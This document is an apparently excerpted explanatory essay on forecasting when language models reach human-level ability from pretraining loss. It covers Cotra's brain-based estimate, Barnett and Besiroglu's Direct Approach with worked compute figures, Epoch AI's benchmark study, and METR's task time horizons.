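The argument can be tested by comparing how well GPT-3 and people predict text. Kokotajlo wrote that if GPT-3 already predicted better than people, the GPT models were probably not fully general, and even GPT-6 and GPT-7 would have massive blind spots. Branwen thought the argument still held, because he believed GPT-3 was much worse than people at prediction.

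The Redwood games later provided evidence against the claim. A model with 125 million parameters beat every player, though nobody would say a model that small has human-level logic or common sense.

Step 2 fails because the loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them depend on reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 200 does, and that on those tokens a person gives the right answer a probability of 90% while a model gives it 10%. The model's loss is then 2.2 nats higher on those tokens, but only 0.011 nats higher on average. On the GPT-3 line, 14% more compute would make up that difference, and so would slightly better guesses about word choice. Branwen himself had written that a model might memorize enough quotes, tropes and sayings to predict very well and still fail completely at common sense, however much data it got.

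*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* points out that training rewards a model for using every feature that helps it guess the next token. People don't practise assigning probabilities to tokens, so a person's loss is a poor measure of how well they reason, and a model can match it early.

But the test only shows that a model can reach a person's loss without general ability, and models might acquire that ability at a lower loss. Kokotajlo accepted in a later discussion that human-level text prediction isn't the same as human-level ability and might come long before it. He thought the two could arrive close together, because developers could retrain a text predictor to act as an agent or combine it with a search program. His opponent expected such a model to be articulate but confused, like someone with amnesia, and thought long-term planning would need separate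 breakthroughs.

### Predicting text is harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a perfect predictor of human text would have to be more capable than the people who wrote it, because guessing what someone will write is harder than writing it. A person can multiply 83 by 89 and type "7387 = 83 × 89", but a model that predicts the line from left to right has to factor 7387. A model predicting the results section of a paper has to guess the results of an experiment the scientist has already run. An author can spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each.

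On this view, training keeps rewarding improvement long after a model has passed the people who wrote the text. That seems right, but it doesn't show how far any real model will get. Several readers objected that training on a hard task doesn't ensure that a system becomes good at it, since a network has limited size and computation per token. For example, no model is going to factor a product of two 300-digit primes in one step. The tokens of the factors are predictable in principle, so they don't add to the entropy of the text, but they would be part of any irreducible loss that researchers estimate from real models.

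How well people predict text is therefore a poor guide to the loss at which a model could do their work. A more demanding standard is that the model writes as well as they do. Two forecasting methods estimate how much compute this would take.

### Cotra's brain-based forecast

In a 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would transform the economy by comparing neural networks with the human brain. As Finnveden describes it in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, the central version has three steps:

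1. Estimate how many parameters a network needs to match people on a task.
2. Use scaling laws to estimate how many samples such a network has to train on.
3. Multiply by the computation per sample, which grows with the task's effective horizon length.

The effective horizon length is the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. For GPT-3 it is one token, because each token gives an immediate score. A person takes about a quarter of a second to process a token. Learning how to learn new skills might require several days' worth of data before anyone could tell whether a strategy was working, and Finnveden put that horizon at about 100,000 times GPT-3's. (The factor is rough, since 100,000 quarter-seconds come to only about seven hours.)

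In Cotra's model, a longer horizon makes training longer, but the network needs about the same number of parameters. Finnveden's upper estimate of 3 × 10^29 FLOP for near-best benchmark scores would rise to 3 × 10^34 FLOP at the longer horizon. So predicting single tokens well may show how large a network has to be to match people, but it is the part of matching them that takes the least compute.

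If near-best benchmark scores mean human-level performance on one-token tasks, the model size at which Finnveden's curves reach those scores is also the size needed for longer tasks. His range of compute corresponds to 1.3 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^14 parameters. The brain has very roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections to which parameters loosely correspond, so the benchmark curves and the synapse count give similar sizes.

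This agreement is weak support at best. Finnveden argued that the benchmarks cover only a small part of what people can do in a moment, and only in language, so models should reach top scores on them before they reach human-level performance on all such tasks. But he also noted that researchers select benchmark questions that models get wrong, which makes the tests harder than ordinary tasks, and that someone might find a much better method than scaling up GPT-3. Overall, he thought his approach was slightly more likely to overestimate the number of parameters than to underestimate it. He also wasn't sure that effective horizon length was a coherent idea.

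Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra's forecast also underestimated how fast effective compute would grow each year.

### The Direct Approach

In 2021 Matthew Barnett made an estimate much like Branwen's by extending the trend in language models' perplexity to the point where it crossed estimates of human perplexity. Barnett (2023), in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, explains that he was wrong to treat the entropy of text as roughly human level. In Hoffmann's formula that entropy is the irreducible loss, which a model reaches only with infinite compute. He concludes that human level must be a little above the irreducible loss, and that a forecaster has to work out how far above.

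Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, answer this with a method they call the Direct Approach. It starts from an identity in information theory:

loss = entropy of human text + D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over human text of ln(p/q), where p is the true probability of a token and q is the probability the model gives it. If the irreducible loss equals the entropy of the text, D is the reducible loss, and a scaling law predicts how D falls with compute.

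D also determines how easily a judge can tell the model's text from a person's. Suppose an ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities and starts with even odds on who wrote a passage. Each token multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, so the logarithm of the odds moves towards the truth by about D per token. The judge stops at 90% confidence, when the odds are 9 to 1 and their logarithm is 2.20. Because the judge is wrong one time in ten, the average evidence at the end is

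0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats

and the judge needs about 1.76/D tokens to get there. For Chinchilla, Hoffmann's formula gives a D of about 0.23, so an ideal judge would recognize its writing after about eight tokens.

People can't do that. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore assume that a trained person gathers evidence more slowly than the ideal judge by a constant factor, which they call the slowdown. (Assuming that the person notices only a fixed fraction of the evidence gives the same result on average.) The number of tokens a human judge needs is then

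k = 1.76 × slowdown / D

They call k the model's k-performance. For example, they imagine a chess program that a grandmaster needs 250 moves, on average, to tell apart from another grandmaster. Nearly all games end before then, so the program should be about as good as a grandmaster, or better.

The inference depends on the fundamental assumption that "indistinguishability implies competence". The reverse isn't true, since a Go program can play much better than any person and still be easy to tell from a human player. A model might therefore be able to do a job long before it could pass for a person doing it, so this method gives an upper bound on the training compute needed for the job.

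### Example: writing a scientific paper

Barnett and Besiroglu worked at Epoch AI, which turned the method into a forecast. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* focuses on scientific research, because automating it would probably transform the economy. The average paper in 2014 had 8.4 pages. At 500 words a page and 0.75 words per token, that is 5,600 tokens. The median estimate of the slowdown, from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, was 53.1. If a judge needs a whole paper to tell the difference, then

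D = 1.76 × 53.1 / 5,600 ≈ 0.017 nats per token

The model's loss therefore has to be within 0.017 nats of the irreducible loss. With 20 training tokens per parameter, Hoffmann's formula reaches that point at about 1.9 × 10^31 FLOP, or 60 million times GPT-3's compute. With the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, it takes 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP, or 520,000 times. (Epoch AI's page gives one of Hoffmann's constants as 306 instead of 406, which would lower the first figure by about 40%.)

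Branwen's 2.2 million lies between these results only by coincidence, because he asked when a model would reach a particular human loss, while this method doesn't use any measurement of how well people predict text. The slowdown affects the result much more than the choice of formula does, as the next table shows. The table keeps the paper at 5,600 tokens and uses the middle and both ends (the 15th and 85th percentiles) of the poll's range.

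| Slowdown | D needed (nats per token) | FLOP, Hoffmann's formula | FLOP, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.84 | 0.003 | 1.5 × 10^36 | 2 × 10^33 |
| 53.1 | 0.017 | 1.9 × 10^31 | 1.6 × 10^29 |
| 290 | 0.091 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The first formula gives answers ten orders of magnitude apart for the same paper. A high slowdown lowers the compute needed because a poor judge is easy to fool. In the bottom row, the compute needed is less than the estimate for Grok 4. It also depends on the length of the task, and under Hoffmann's formula a task with twice as many tokens needs about 100 times as much compute.

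Barnett suggested guessing the slowdown from experience. Someone who thinks Chinchilla can reason coherently over the length of a tweet, but not a short blog post, should choose a slowdown between 10 and 50, which the formula translates to about 80 to 390 tokens of Chinchilla's writing. Reasoning like this led him to a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a "reasonable hard upper bound" of 10^40. In a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, he centred his own distribution at about 10^32 FLOP, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

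Epoch AI's forecast allows for a range of task lengths, mostly between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, and adds trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. It also lowers the compute requirement, because the method gives an upper bound. On a logarithmic scale, the adjustment reduces the requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP to five-sevenths of its original size, which turns 1.9 × 10^31 FLOP into about 3 × 10^29. The forecast gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th percentile of 2084.

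Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* tested how much the forecast depends on the guessed inputs. Reasonable-seeming changes to the slowdown and task length moved the median decades later. Changes in the other direction never moved it earlier than 2025, because the forecast takes into account that no transformative AI had appeared by 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI calls its own inputs illustrative and highly speculative.

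### Objections to the Direct Approach

One reader of Barnett's post objected that the irreducible loss has nothing to do with human level. It is the loss that one kind of model, trained in one way on one collection of text, approaches in the limit. People predict tokens much worse than GPT models do, so the reader saw no reason for this loss to indicate human reasoning.

Barnett agreed that the irreducible loss depends on the kind of model, but thought it should equal the entropy of the text if the models could represent a wide enough range of patterns. He admitted that Transformers might fall short of this, for instance because they can use only a limited amount of earlier text. On the second part, he replied that the method has almost nothing to do with how well people predict tokens, because it concerns whether people can tell a model's long outputs from human writing.

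The second answer is right, so the Redwood results don't count against his method. The first answer leaves a serious problem. The model in the example has to come within 0.017 nats of the entropy of human text, but the two published estimates of the irreducible loss differ by 0.12 nats, seven times as much. If even 0.02 nats of the estimated irreducible loss came from the limits of Transformers, no amount of compute would bring the model that close.

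Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, liked the approach and recommended publishing it, but doubted several of its assumptions. A constant slowdown in how judges update seemed odd to him, because judges who noticed it could correct for it. He suspected that people also misread some evidence as pointing the wrong way. He also noted that a model might write almost exactly like a person but occasionally make a mistake that reveals it is a model, as image generators used to do with hands.

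This last objection is stronger than Sempere's brief mention suggests. In the example, D adds up to 93 nats over a whole paper. Suppose a model writes papers as scientists do, except that half of them contain a fatal error no scientist would make. This halves its probability for any sound paper, which adds ln 2 (0.69) nats to its loss on that paper. If 99 papers in 100 had the error, the added loss would still be only 4.6 nats. A model could therefore easily meet the loss target while making a fatal error in nearly every paper. A scientist would spot the error at once, so the judge's slowdown wouldn't be constant, and the loss wouldn't show whether the model could do research.

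What the loss shows about ability also depends on which text it covers. Hoffmann's formula comes from general web text and books, and Barnett acknowledged that it might be a poor guide to learning scientific reasoning. A commenter suspected that developers had already used nearly all the scientific papers they could get. If so, additional text would have little to do with science, and it might lower the average loss without improving the model's research. Another reader doubted that new discoveries can count as samples from the distribution of past papers. Barnett replied that GPT-3.5 could already write new poems, which suggests that models learn some of the skill behind the text. That is a fair point about poems, but scientific discoveries also have to be true.

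### How well loss predicts test scores

Whether small differences in loss reliably correspond to differences in ability is partly an empirical question. In a 2021 discussion, Branwen called loss "useless" for forecasting intermediate abilities. He asked why a model with a loss of 0.8 bits per character would be useful when one at 0.9 was largely useless. He argued that the trend in loss couldn't show when a model would learn from a few examples, write working code or break into a computer. He thought it could show only when a model had reached human level, which would be too late to be helpful. Another participant replied that most measurable abilities should change smoothly with loss. He cited a Google paper in which human ratings of the sensibleness and specificity of a chatbot's replies rose in nearly a straight line as perplexity fell.

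Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested the relationship between loss and benchmark score on 11 model designs at 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers calculated each model's loss from its parameter count and number of training tokens, then fitted S-shaped curves of benchmark score against loss, much like Finnveden's. They also left out the largest models and predicted their scores from the rest.

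For two broad collections of tasks, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, the predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points over a tenfold increase in compute, and by more over larger increases. Scores on individual tasks were much less regular, and some jumped in ways that could not be predicted from smaller models' results. More than half were still predictable to within 10%. The researchers expected models to outperform people on BIG-Bench at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 190 times GPT-3's compute, and gave a 90% chance that this would happen by 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

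These results support both sides of the 2021 discussion. Average scores over many tasks follow compute fairly closely, but the specific abilities Branwen asked about are the hardest to predict. The researchers calculated the models' losses from a scaling law instead of measuring them, so the study shows that scores rise with parameters and training text but is weaker evidence about loss itself. Its tenfold range is also far shorter than the range covered by the 2020 extrapolations.

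Until about 2023, such studies also had the advantage that the models they compared had learned mostly by predicting text, so compute and loss described most of what the developers had done. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* wrote that the abilities of a model trained only to predict human text had become an "academic" question by 2024, because developers were using so many other kinds of training.

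### Abilities that pretraining loss doesn't measure

After pretraining, most frontier models since late 2024 are also trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program or another model can check. At run time, they generate thousands of intermediate tokens of reasoning before they answer. Yudkowsky's example of 7387 shows why this reasoning helps. To predict the line "7387 = 83 × 89" during pretraining, a model has to produce the factors without any working, and pretraining loss measures only how well it does this. When it answers a question, it can first write out the divisions and check them.

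In the example of the flawed papers, the gain from reinforcement learning would barely change the loss. If training cut the share of papers with a fatal error from 50% to 1%, the loss on a sound paper would fall by about 0.68 nats, out of a total of roughly 9,500. Reinforcement learning might even increase the loss on web text, because it rewards giving one good answer rather than matching the range of things people would write.

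Some of the clearest evidence comes from METR, which measures AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to a review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, GPT-2's time horizon was two seconds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 50 minutes and o3's was nearly two hours in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) lists at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and says longer measurements are unreliable with its current tasks.

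The time horizon began to grow faster at about the time developers began training models to reason. It rose only from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 9 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, and neither model had learned to reason at length. METR found in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR lowered some recent values by up to 20% in March 2026, but that change is small compared with the difference between the two rates.

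METR's tests of GPT-5 suggest that extra run-time computation isn't enough by itself. GPT-4o's time horizon levelled off at around 10 minutes however many tokens it could use, while GPT-5's rose above two hours with the most tokens. GPT-5 had probably learned to use long reasoning, but it also had better pretraining, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Forecasters disagree about how much each contributed. One group estimates that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was equivalent to a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, and one of its members thinks most of the recent gains did not come from using more compute at run time.

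Pretraining loss couldn't settle the question even if developers published it. Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of 1.83 nats at GPT-4's estimated compute and 1.76 nats at 100 times that compute. A model could go from completing tasks of a few minutes to completing tasks of several hours while its pretraining loss fell by 4% or less.

The record also counts against the longest horizons in Cotra's model. Twelve hours is about 170,000 quarter-seconds, so a model that had to learn entirely at that horizon would need about 170,000 times the compute of one that learned from single tokens. No published estimate of a training run comes close to that. Developers seem to have found a method that needs much less compute: pretraining on single tokens, then using reinforcement learning on longer tasks. METR's horizon isn't the same as Cotra's, though. Its tasks are mostly software, where a test can show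 within seconds whether a change worked. A research project that takes a year to show results may still take far more compute to learn from.
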